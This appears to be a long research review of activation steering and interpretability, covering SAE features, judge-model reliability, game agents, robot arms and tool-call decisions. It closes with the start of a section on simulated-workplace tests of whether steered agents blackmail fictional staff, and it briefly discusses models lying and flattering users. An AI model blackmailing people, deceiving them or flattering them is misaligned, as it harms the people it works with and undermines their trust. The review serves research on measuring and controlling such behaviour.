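Of two features with clear labels, only one could steer the model towards its label. The first, in an early layer, responded strongly to "primary", with an input score of 0.822, but its output score was close to zero. When the researchers amplified it after the words "She saw a", the model eventually repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The second, in a later layer, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808 for "hair". Amplifying it at the right strength led the model to write a sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

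In a sample of 6,800 features from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Features in the middle layers scored low on both. The Golden Gate feature came from a middle layer of Claude, so these scores may miss features that influence the text in less direct ways than promoting particular words.

Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. They describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement, but their own scores without this selection show that much of it had another cause:

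| Layer | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues, all features | Arad and colleagues, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, repeating the test raised the score by 0.247, and selecting the features added only 0.083. The selected features also cover fewer concepts. The experiment supports the claim that features with high output scores steer better, but it doesn't show that an SAE can steer a model towards any concept a researcher chooses.

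Poor labels are another reason for the low scores. One of the concepts in AxBench was "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", which a reader could find in almost any text. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features by comparing their activity with the tags users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With labels such as "baseball", SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, although prompting still did better. They also used the output score to select features, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Features chosen by what they respond to can therefore steer well if their labels are good.

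Better ways to select features may still help. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing the features whose activity correlates most strongly with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. Other features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour often work about as well. This may be because an SAE has split one concept across several features.

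### How far judge models agree with people

Arad and colleagues suggest that the unselected features scored higher the second time because the instructions had to be redrawn and because the judge model may score inconsistently. If repeating a test can raise a score from 0.140 to 0.387, the scores are considerably uncertain.

Bhalla and colleagues compared their judge model's coherence ratings with those of people who rated 100 outputs from each model without knowing how they had been made. The correlations were 0.94 for Llama 3 8B, 0.80 for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and 0.71 for GPT-2 Small. The judge also tended to give lower ratings to text in which a grammar checker found more errors, with correlations from −0.78 to −0.96. These results are good evidence that the judge can recognise broken text, but much weaker evidence that it can assess subtler qualities. When Luo and colleagues compared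 a judge model with people on free writing from models steered away from flattery, agreement was well below the minimum they had set.

Judges can also miss the concept itself. In the AxBench evaluation, Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies that had received 0 for concept even though they were about the target topic or something very close to it. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one such mistake reduces it to 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher marks than GPT-4o mini on some of the scales. There was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but the trial was probably too small to rule this out.

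The judge's marks also depend on how its instructions are worded. Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt that asked about the concept and the instruction together, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They added the fluency mark because a steered model could otherwise score well with incoherent fragments that mentioned the right things. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before marking worked much better than asking for the mark alone.

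Length affects the results even when a program does the scoring. If each sentence has a 10% chance of mentioning the bridge, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ sentences is

$$1 - 0.9^k$$

If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the concept, the chance that an output mentions it at least once is 19% for two sentences and 65% for ten. Bhalla and colleagues generated only 30 tokens per output, and they note that the success rate of prompting approaches 100% as outputs get longer. Comparisons between methods are therefore fair only if the outputs are about the same length. Longer outputs can also reveal more damage from steering, because a reply that starts well may later become repetitive.

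### Topics, flattery and honesty

A reader can tell from one reply whether a model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. To judge whether a reply like "No, that's wrong" is evidence about flattery, the reader has to know what the user claimed and whether it was true. Flattery is a pattern across replies, so researchers need to test the model on the same facts both when the user is right and when the user is wrong.

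Suppose that, before steering, a model disagrees with 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones. After steering against flattery, it disagrees with 70% of false claims and 40% of true ones. The gap between the two rates has shrunk from 35 to 30 percentage points, so the model's disagreement is now a slightly less reliable sign that a claim is false. A reader who saw only the model correcting more mistakes would miss this and call the steering a success. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in their test, where steering helped when the user was wrong but mostly hurt when the user was right.

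Such comparisons also need many replies. With 100 independent replies, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points at 95% confidence, so a change of a few points could easily be due to chance.

An average can also hide what steering does to individual cases. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) studied how language models interpret words such as "some". People often take "some pets sleep in the sun" to mean that not all of them do, but rarely take "warm" to mean "not hot". Cho pushed the activations of four models towards the "not all" reading, using 121 pairs of words. Applying the same push to every pair made this reading much more common, but removed the differences between words. The correlation between the models' preferences before and after steering ranged from −0.02 to 0.05. A single sentence about pets would have shown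 the intended change but not this loss.

When Cho varied the strength from pair to pair, the correlation rose to between 0.27 and 0.39. Some of this improvement may come from the varied strengths themselves rather than from differences that the models already represented. The experiment measured whether the edited activations became more similar to those for "not all" than to those for "all", but didn't test whether the edits would change what the models wrote.

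Honesty is harder to check than flattery, because a false statement may be a lie or a mistake. None of the three AxBench scales measures whether a reply is true, so a fluent but false reply on the right topic can get the top score. A list of correct answers would identify false replies, but to show that one was a lie, researchers would also need evidence that the model had the right information. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception in Claude, but they caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

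## Agents in games and robots

There is rarely doubt about what an agent did in a video game, whereas it can be hard to tell from a model's text whether the model lied. The game program records every position, collision and score, and researchers can reload a level and replay it with one activation changed. If the agent also draws the same random numbers, the two rollouts are identical until the first action that differs. Researchers can therefore use games to ask whether actions are inherently hard to check, or only hard to check in environments that nobody can record and repeat.

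*Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, argues that agents are harder to study than language models partly because their behaviour is harder to reproduce. To isolate an agent's behaviour, researchers have to recreate the environment and the actions that led up to it, whereas for a language model a prompt may be enough. In a small game, though, recreating the environment takes very little work.

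### Explanations drawn from saliency maps

Researchers have not always used this control. Many explanations of game-playing agents come from saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the screen to show which areas most affect the agent's choice of action. To make one, a researcher can blur a small area of the screen, measure how much the network's scores for the possible actions change, and repeat this for every area. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

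Atrey and colleagues then changed the game to test three explanations that the maps suggested. In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map was bright around a gap in the wall, which fits a popular explanation that agents learn to aim the ball through such tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it faded when the researchers moved the bricks left and grew stronger when they moved them right.

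In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map was bright over the displayed score. Resetting or scrambling the score made the agent play worse, but the map hardly changed, so it didn't show which changes would affect play. Enemies close to the player also seemed brighter than distant ones, but when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and brightness never exceeded 0.063 in either direction.

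These tests used one agent per game, and they don't show that the survey's untested claims are false. They are better evidence about the maps than about the agents, because an agent could aim at tunnels even if the map doesn't track them. But they show why changing the game is better than changing the pixels. Blurring can create a screen that the game would never display, much as strong steering can create activations that a model would never reach by itself.

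### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed an agent's activations instead. Their agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

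The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. When the researchers placed the cheese in different parts of the same maze, the strongest activations in 11 of these channels moved with it.

To test whether the agent uses these channels to locate the cheese, the researchers replaced the 11 grids with grids from another maze. They then checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The gap supports the claim that the channels carry the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

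A smaller test on 30 mazes included randomly chosen channels as a control. Replacing the 11 cheese channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and 1.26% with the cheese in a random place. For 11 random channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was in a random place, as expected, but the increase was modest.

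Mini and colleagues also redirected the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this over many mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and calculated how likely the agent was to take the right action at each step of the shortest route:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

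Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the right action $a_i$ at position $s_i$. The root makes long and short routes comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695.

With an average probability of 0.647 per step, the agent's chance of walking a ten-step route without a single deviation is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3%. The agent can take a wrong step and still reach the target, so its success rate would be higher than that, but this measure doesn't give it. Squares far from the usual path to the corner were harder to target.

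The researchers could also put real cheese on the target square and compare its effect with that of the edits. Real cheese attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating the cheese. Cui and colleagues had to photograph real rooms to get such a reference for the lamp experiment, but a program can produce one for any square in a maze.

The same comparison helped to explain a steering vector. Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference from the agent's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese in a test on 100 mazes. In two example mazes, the agent behaved as it did when the cheese was actually removed, but in a third it did not. Adding the vector had no effect on how often the agent sought the cheese, so the vector's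 strength can't simply control how much the agent pursues cheese.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

CoinRun is a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, past buzzsaws and moving enemies, to a coin at the far end. For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained a network that failed about one level in 200. The network had no memory and chose each action from a single small picture. They measured how the activations in one layer affected the network's estimate of its chance of success, and combined the layer's channels into a few features. One feature responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

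They then edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of object. If the network uses the buzzsaw feature to detect buzzsaws, the edited agent should hit more of them and otherwise play as before. The game records what the agent collided with, so a program could count the failures by cause. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed.

| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
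|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited for buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After the first edit, failures at buzzsaws rose from 37 levels to 1,276, and no other kind of failure increased. Each edit mostly caused the failures it was supposed to cause, so the two also act as controls for each other. The second edit was less specific. After it, collisions with enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

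The last row shows how a completely blind agent would perform, because the buzzsaws were invisible. Failures at buzzsaws rose by 31.83 percentage points in that case and by 12.39 after the edit, so the edited agent was only about 39% blind by this measure. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network therefore has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Researchers who erase a concept from an image generator rarely have such a clear reference for complete removal.

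Some claims about this network can't be checked from its actions alone. At one point, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background raised the network's estimate of success from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network treated the shape as a coin. This didn't change the agent's behaviour.

Labelling features was also far less exact than counting collisions. Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels. For a network trained on only 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable.

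The 10,000 levels can't show whether the agent was heading for the coin, because the coin was always at the end. When other researchers moved the coin in a slightly different version of the game, an agent trained in the usual way ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Even many exact measurements can miss a disposition if every level puts the coin in the same place.

### Why a changed plan is a stronger test than a changed move

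In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied whether an agent had learned to plan without being programmed to do so.

They trained probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never. Probes given only the board did much worse, so the activations contained information that was not easy to read from the board. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

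To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short solution and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short one. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. At the square where the long route began, they added the direction for the turn onto that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, making each set by rotating and mirroring 25 original levels.

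| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often. Their results also varied so much that, for the agent's route at layer 3, at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than 60% of levels. They probably succeeded so often because the agent is good at Sokoban and each level has only two obvious solutions, so any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short route may send it along the long one.

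A single changed move would be even weaker evidence. Many disturbances could make the agent turn right instead of left, and the turn alone does not show what the agent will do next. A changed plan should produce a predictable series of later moves, including moves on squares that the researchers did not edit. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes decoded a new route from the activations a few steps after the edit, and the agent followed it. This supports the claim that the edit changed the agent's moves by changing its plan.

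The evidence is limited because the researchers added the "never" direction at every step, so the agent was not free to return to the short route. They also show the altered plans in selected examples, without counting how often the new plan appeared across all the levels.

Two other results make the claim about planning more convincing. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the plans they read from its activations predicted its later actions more accurately. They also tested versions of the agent saved during training and found that extra time began to help it solve more levels at about the same stage as its plans became readable.

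### Steering robots in simulators

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models are a harder case. These models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and produce commands for the robot's motors. In a simulator, researchers can still reset the scene exactly and run thousands of trials.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for units whose output vectors promote words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", and held groups of these units at a fixed high value. In simulated household tasks, with ten rollouts per task at each setting, the robot arm's movements were on average 27.73% larger when the "fast" units were held high than when the "slow" ones were. The size of the movements doesn't show whether the arm still completed its task.

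Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, made a much larger change. They recorded a model's activations while a simulated robot carried out task A, then copied them into the model while it faced a different scene and an instruction to do task B. At each step $t$, they compared the resulting command $a_t$ with the commands for the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

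A positive value means the command was closer to task A. In the model π0.5, the value was positive 99.6% of the time across 1,968 episodes, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of the episodes. Random directions of the same size had no more effect than chance.

That rate leaves out steps where the two similarities were nearly equal. Those steps make up 0.3% of the total for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, which had a rate of 99.8%. The choice of readout mattered even more for GR00T N1.5, where the rate was 57.0% when the researchers compared commands and 6.7% when they compared the velocity of the robot's hand. The simulator can record every movement exactly, but researchers still have to decide what counts as following task A.

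The models did contain information about the task B instruction. Simple probes on late layers could distinguish different kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. The probes alone would have been very misleading about how much the robot's behaviour depended on the instruction.

Running the robot also exposed a fault that a standard measure of SAE quality had missed. Grant and colleagues averaged the activations for a series of planned movements before passing them through an SAE. The reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variation, but putting it back into π0.5 cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%.

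### Trials on physical arms

Häon and colleagues also tested a different model, π0-FAST, on a real arm after fine-tuning it on a small set of their own demonstrations. In one task, the arm lifted a toy penguin into a basket, and they measured the greatest height reached in ten rollouts per condition. The "low" units produced the lowest movements, random units made little difference, and the "high" units had no clear effect. They suggest that the model may already have treated its usual path as high. That would be hard to tell apart from a feature that doesn't control height.

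Grant and colleagues repeated their experiment on a robot arm running π0.5. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, activations copied from a block-stacking task made the arm stack the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. In the reverse swap, the arm moved the toy in 18 of 26. The arm did the other task in none of 49 trials without copied activations, and in 1 of 48 with random directions. These are large effects, but with so few trials, the success rate for the reverse swap could plausibly be from 50% to 84%.

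They then moved the object for the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations represent a movement to fixed coordinates rather than an object to fetch, and that this explains why such robots often fail when someone moves an object slightly.

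The first conclusion is better supported than the second. The researchers copied the activations near the end of the part of the model that generates movements, and on the physical arm they also reused the random noise from the recording. This comes close to replaying the recorded commands, so it would be surprising if the arm had gone anywhere else. Without copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position, which suggests that the model uses the camera pictures to decide where to move.

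### Commands that a robot never carries out

Häon and colleagues tested speed differently from height. They ran every steered and unsteered version of π0-FAST on the same camera pictures, which made the comparison clean, but the arm carried out only the unsteered commands. Steering the "slow" units produced the smallest planned movements. Because the arm never moved under steering, the test couldn't show whether small changes would add up or whether the arm would still grip the toy.

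*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) makes the same distinction. Researchers can reset a simulator to exactly the same state, but can only approximate this on a real robot, for example by putting objects back in their places on a table. Only actions the robot carries out can support strong claims about an intervention's effects. A language model that uses software tools falls in between, because researchers can restore its files but cannot undo the effects of its messages on people.

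*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) includes both kinds of test. The researchers edited features at the word for an object, so that an instruction to pick up an apple made the robot reach for a banana. They compared SAEs with a method whose features can each cover several directions. The first test measured only the movement the model predicted. Editing SAE features produced 81.9% of the shift from replacing all the activations at that word, and the other method produced 83.8%, so the two looked about equally good.

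The difference was much clearer when the robot carried out the whole task, with 60 trials for each method:

| Stage | SAE features | Features with several directions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes for the other object | 88.3% | 100% |
| Robot grasps it | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Robot puts it in the basket | 75.0% | 93.3% |

The researchers edited a word because the instruction stays the same throughout a rollout. They also changed where the model located an object in the camera image, but tested this only on predicted movements. Once the robot moves, the object appears elsewhere in the image, so an edit would have to follow it from step to step.

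## Changing an agent's decision to use a tool

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a web search, a calculator or a program that sends email. To call one, the model writes structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs, and other software carries out the call. Every action therefore begins as text, and many researchers score only the choice the model makes before any tool runs. This choice is an easier-to-measure proxy for the agent's behaviour.

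The model usually chooses between calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, answering directly, and declining. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats declining as the right choice when more information from the user would not solve the problem.

Researchers can read the choice from the model's probabilities without letting it write a reply. In many models, every tool call opens with the same special marker. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, therefore score a request $q$ by the log-probability that the marker comes first:

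$$s(q) = \log p(\text{marker} \mid q)$$

Another method gives the model four complete replies, one for each option, and treats the one to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. Both methods take little compute. Neither involves randomness, so any difference between a run with an intervention and a run without it is due to the intervention.

### How SAKIKO decides when to intervene

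*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the four-reply method in SAKIKO, a procedure for testing whether an intervention repairs a model's decisions about tool use. Most of the paper's tests use When2Call, a benchmark of 3,652 requests, each with four candidate replies.

The method first sorts a model's errors by the right action and the action the model chose instead. Two common errors are calling a tool when the model should have declined and calling one when it should have asked a question. Each type of error gets its own correction vector, because a vector that fixes one type may make another worse.

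A router then controls when to intervene. It is a probe that reads the activations at the end of the request and estimates whether the model is about to make a particular error. If the estimate is below a threshold, the model's decision stays the same. The router doesn't have to be very accurate. In the main tests, a threshold was acceptable if half of the decisions it picked out during development were real errors.

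When the router fires, the model processes the request again with a steering vector added at one layer. This second pass is necessary because the router reads a later layer than the one the vector changes. The vector's length is the typical size of the activations at the layer where it is added, multiplied by a chosen dose. Li and Li found its direction by calculating which small changes in the activations would most raise the score of the right action relative to the wrong one, then averaging over training examples.

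As a control, they repeated the test with 59 random directions of the same length and the same router. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random directions that do at least as well}}{60}$$

In the three main tests, no random direction did as well as the chosen one, so $p$ was 1/60 (about 0.017), the lowest value this design can give. Two models in earlier tests failed such a comparison. In Mistral 7B, the chosen direction produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, while random directions averaged 29.

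### A net gain of 55 decisions

The main example comes from Phi-3.5-mini, a small model that Li and Li tested on 548 requests. The router fired on 293 of them, including 200 that the model had gotten wrong and 93 that it had gotten right.

| Before the intervention | After the intervention | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 107 |
| Wrong | The same wrong action | 47 |
| Wrong | A different wrong action | 46 |
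| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

The intervention fixed 107 decisions and broke 52, a net gain of 55. This raised the number of correct decisions in the whole test from 264 to 319, or from 48% to 58%. An intervention that fixed 55 decisions and broke none would have had the same net gain, but this one broke 56% of the correct decisions it touched. Making the router more cautious didn't solve the problem. Even at a threshold of 0.9, more than half of the correct decisions it touched became wrong.

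The direction clearly mattered, since a random direction and the reversed one each gained only 14, and a direction meant for another type of error lost 17. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the direction has an effect, but not that the effect is specific.

This run broke the most decisions of the five that Li and Li report for this model. The number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52, so 56% is not typical. The net gain stayed between 53 and 67, so a reader who saw only the net gain would not know that the number of broken decisions varied threefold.

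### Why leaving a wrong action may not fix the error

If a model can only call a tool or not call one, an intervention that switches it away from the wrong action always produces the right one. With four options, the model could instead switch to one of two other wrong actions. Suppose the model should decline, and its scores are −1.0 for calling a tool, −1.2 for asking and −1.5 for declining. An intervention lowers the score for calling to −1.4 and raises the score for declining to −1.3. Both changes are in the right direction, but asking now has the highest score, so the model asks.

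Of the 153 wrong decisions that changed to a different action in Phi-3.5-mini, 107 (70%) became correct. The other 46 changed to another wrong action, so they don't affect the net gain.

Li and Li illustrate this with three requests about flights. In each, the intervention makes the model ask a question instead of calling a flight-search tool. This corrects the model's decision when the user hasn't said where the flight leaves from. When the user wants to know a flight's status and no available tool can look it up, both the search and the question are wrong, because the model asks for a flight number that it can't use. When the user has already given every detail, the original call was right and the question is unnecessary.

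### The rule for licensing a claim

Before the main tests, Li and Li set ten conditions that an intervention must meet to count as a repair. Three concern the test itself, which must include at least 30 errors of the relevant type, reproduce the original decisions exactly at a dose of zero, and run without technical failures. The fourth is the comparison with random directions. Four more require that most decisions that move away from the wrong action reach the right one, both in the measured result and at the lower end of its 95% interval. The last two require that the intervention break at most 5% of the model's correct decisions, both in the measured result and at the upper end of its interval.

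They applied this rule to three models that sometimes called a tool when they should have declined.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of this type | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| Reached the right action | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Reached another wrong action | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Correct decisions touched | 6 | 50 | 11 |
| Correct decisions broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claim of repair | Licensed | Declined | Declined |

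The two Qwen models had almost identical net gains, at 40 and 39. But of the decisions that moved away from the wrong action, only 58% reached the right one in Qwen3-4B, compared with 73% in Qwen3-8B. The interval for Qwen3-4B runs from 46% to 70%, so the true share could be below half. The interval for Qwen3-8B starts at 60%.

Even the supported claim is narrow, because the 5% limit applies to all 211 decisions that Qwen3-8B originally got right, and the router touched only six of them. It broke none of the six, but the true rate of damage among touched decisions could still be as high as 39%. Li and Li acknowledge this and calculate that showing a rate below 5% would require at least 59 touched decisions with none broken. No model in the study met that standard.

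The result is also weak evidence about mechanism. Li and Li adjusted the scores of the four replies directly, without changing any activations. In Qwen3-8B, this corrected 37 errors, compared with 38 for the vector. It changed more decisions to another wrong action, 21 compared with 14, but the difference could be due to chance.

### A vector that switches tool calls on and off

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that changing a single verb in a coding request could determine whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. The model often called one when asked to "write" a function, but replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They collected 500 pairs of requests in which the verb changed whether the model called a tool, and averaged the difference in layer 24 activations over 300 of those pairs.

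On the other 200 pairs, adding this vector to the "discuss" requests raised the share of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" requests lowered the share from 100% to 0%. It worked equally well on requests for web searches, database queries and emails, after the researchers adjusted its length for each. A random vector of the same length changed none of those decisions.

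The researchers chose these short requests because the model's decision depended on one word. They also tried the vector at single decision points in long customer-service conversations, where the model had 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors changed at most 1.5% of decisions. The vector still has an effect in realistic conversations, but it is much less reliable there than on the short requests.

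The study also has better evidence about mechanism than most steering experiments. When a request used a neutral verb, the average probability of a tool call was 0.85, but it fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the part of the instructions that shows how to format a call. The instructions seem to create a tendency to call tools, which verbs like "discuss" then suppress. To test this, Gong and colleagues switched off five features that were more active for such verbs, out of 655,360 in the relevant layers. The model then called a tool in 25.5% of the "discuss" requests, so it was relying on these features for some of the suppression, but not all of it.

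### An edit that works for one question only

If an intervention makes an agent choose as though a user had different permissions, the agent should also answer questions about those permissions differently. *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) tested this in Qwen3.5-27B. The model had to pick the cheapest service that a user was allowed to book, under rules about permissions or arrival times. For each case, the researchers trained a vector to make the model choose the service that would be right under a different condition, such as another set of permissions. They used two sets of training menus.

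| Out of 128 menus | First set, before → after | Second set, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Right service, familiar menus | 35 → 119 | 33 → 114 |
| Whole action right, familiar menus | 24 → 68 | 18 → 64 |
| Right service, rearranged menus | 37 → 30 | 35 → 33 |
| Right answer about whether a service is allowed | 24 → 24 | 23 → 23 |

On familiar menus, the vector led the model to the right service under the new condition more often than simply telling it about the condition, which worked in only 65 and 64 cases. But when the researchers reassigned the same prices and requirements to different services, the gain disappeared. In one example, the model kept choosing a service that had cost 24 during training, although it now cost 41 and required permissions that the user would not have. The vector seems to have worked more by making the model prefer certain names than by making it apply a different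 rule.

The model's answers about whether a service was allowed were word-for-word identical with and without the vector. The model could answer such questions, since it got 96 and 99 right when told about the new condition in text.

This failure involved one kind of edit, so it doesn't show that interventions fail in general. The vector changed the model at a single word, near the last layer. When Sun and Kazakov instead replaced most of the model's stored record of the earlier conversation, all 256 of its answers about permissions followed the new condition.

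### Recognising the need for a tool

An agent may call a tool it doesn't need because it doesn't recognise that it could manage without it, or because it recognises this and calls the tool anyway. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to distinguish these causes. They had four models answer each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary for a model if it failed at least once. When the models had access to tools, their decisions to call one or not didn't match this measure of need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

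The researchers trained two probes on the model's activations, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other to predict whether it would call one. In most of the cases they traced where the model's action didn't match its need, the first probe had predicted the need correctly. They call this a knowing-doing gap. At the point where the model produces its next word, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular.

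Cheng and colleagues tested the action probe by steering. Pushing the activations along its direction reversed between 66.2% and 100% of the decisions that didn't match the need for a tool, depending on the model and the task. They could not test the recognition probe this way, because no output shows what a model recognises. If steering along that probe's direction changed the number of tool calls, that would show that the direction affects calls, but not that it represents recognition.

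Asking a model whether it needs a tool doesn't reliably show whether it does. When the researchers asked this before the model decided whether to call one, its answers correlated weakly at best with the measured need (−0.04 to 0.23). Asking also changed the model's decision in 18% to 49% of cases, so the researchers were no longer observing the original decision.

The first probe might therefore detect something other than recognition. It learned to predict when a model would fail, and a long sum is more likely to cause failure whether or not the model represents its own limits. This could also explain why the probe worked less well on factual questions, where the wording reveals less about the difficulty. The probe is still useful, because using it to force or block tool calls reduced mismatches in Qwen3-8B from 41.58% to 9.42% on arithmetic.

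### What happens after the decision

A score based on the first choice can count a tool call that would never run. Chen and colleagues found that strong steering made some models produce badly formed calls or invent tool names. Their score also misses calls that begin partway through a reply. For models that reason first, they had to skip the reasoning to read the decision.

The agents therefore also ran real web searches. On questions about obscure facts, steering Qwen3-4B towards tool use raised its accuracy from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. This gain in accuracy is much stronger evidence that the extra calls were useful than a higher call rate would be.

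More control over tool calls doesn't always improve the answers. A month earlier, in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had steered models as they chose a tool and scored them on whole tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered to make fewer calls, its accuracy fell slightly in mathematics, from 51.0% to 48.3%, and more on questions that needed current information, from 56.0% to 45.0%. The steered runs used a different prompt format from the unsteered ones, which may explain part of the loss.

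An agent can also make the right first decision but fail at the next step. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the missing detail or tool after it had correctly asked or declined, then checked whether it made the right call. Qwen3-8B made the right first decision in 42.00% of cases with one steering method and 40.50% with instructions in the prompt. But it completed the next step in only 16.25% of cases with steering, compared with 24.50% with instructions.

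They also ran 600 longer conversations in which software carried out each call and returned the result, so later decisions depended on earlier ones. With Qwen3-8B, the best steering method succeeded in 10.5% of these conversations, compared with 8.33% without steering and 9.5% with instructions. The difference between steering and instructions is six conversations, which could easily be due to chance.

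These conversations took place in a simulated environment, where a mistaken call harms nobody. The first-choice score is even further from real consequences. Gong and colleagues counted a success when their vector made the model begin a call to its email tool. They didn't check who would receive the message or what it would say.

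## Steering and harmful acts in simulated workplaces

To find out whether a change inside a model makes an agent more likely to blackmail someone, researchers need a situation where blackmail is possible but nobody gets hurt. They usually invent a company, fill an inbox with emails, and give the model tools to read and answer them. The staff and the harm are fictional, so the agent's behavior is a proxy for what it would do in a real office.

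### Desperation and blackmail

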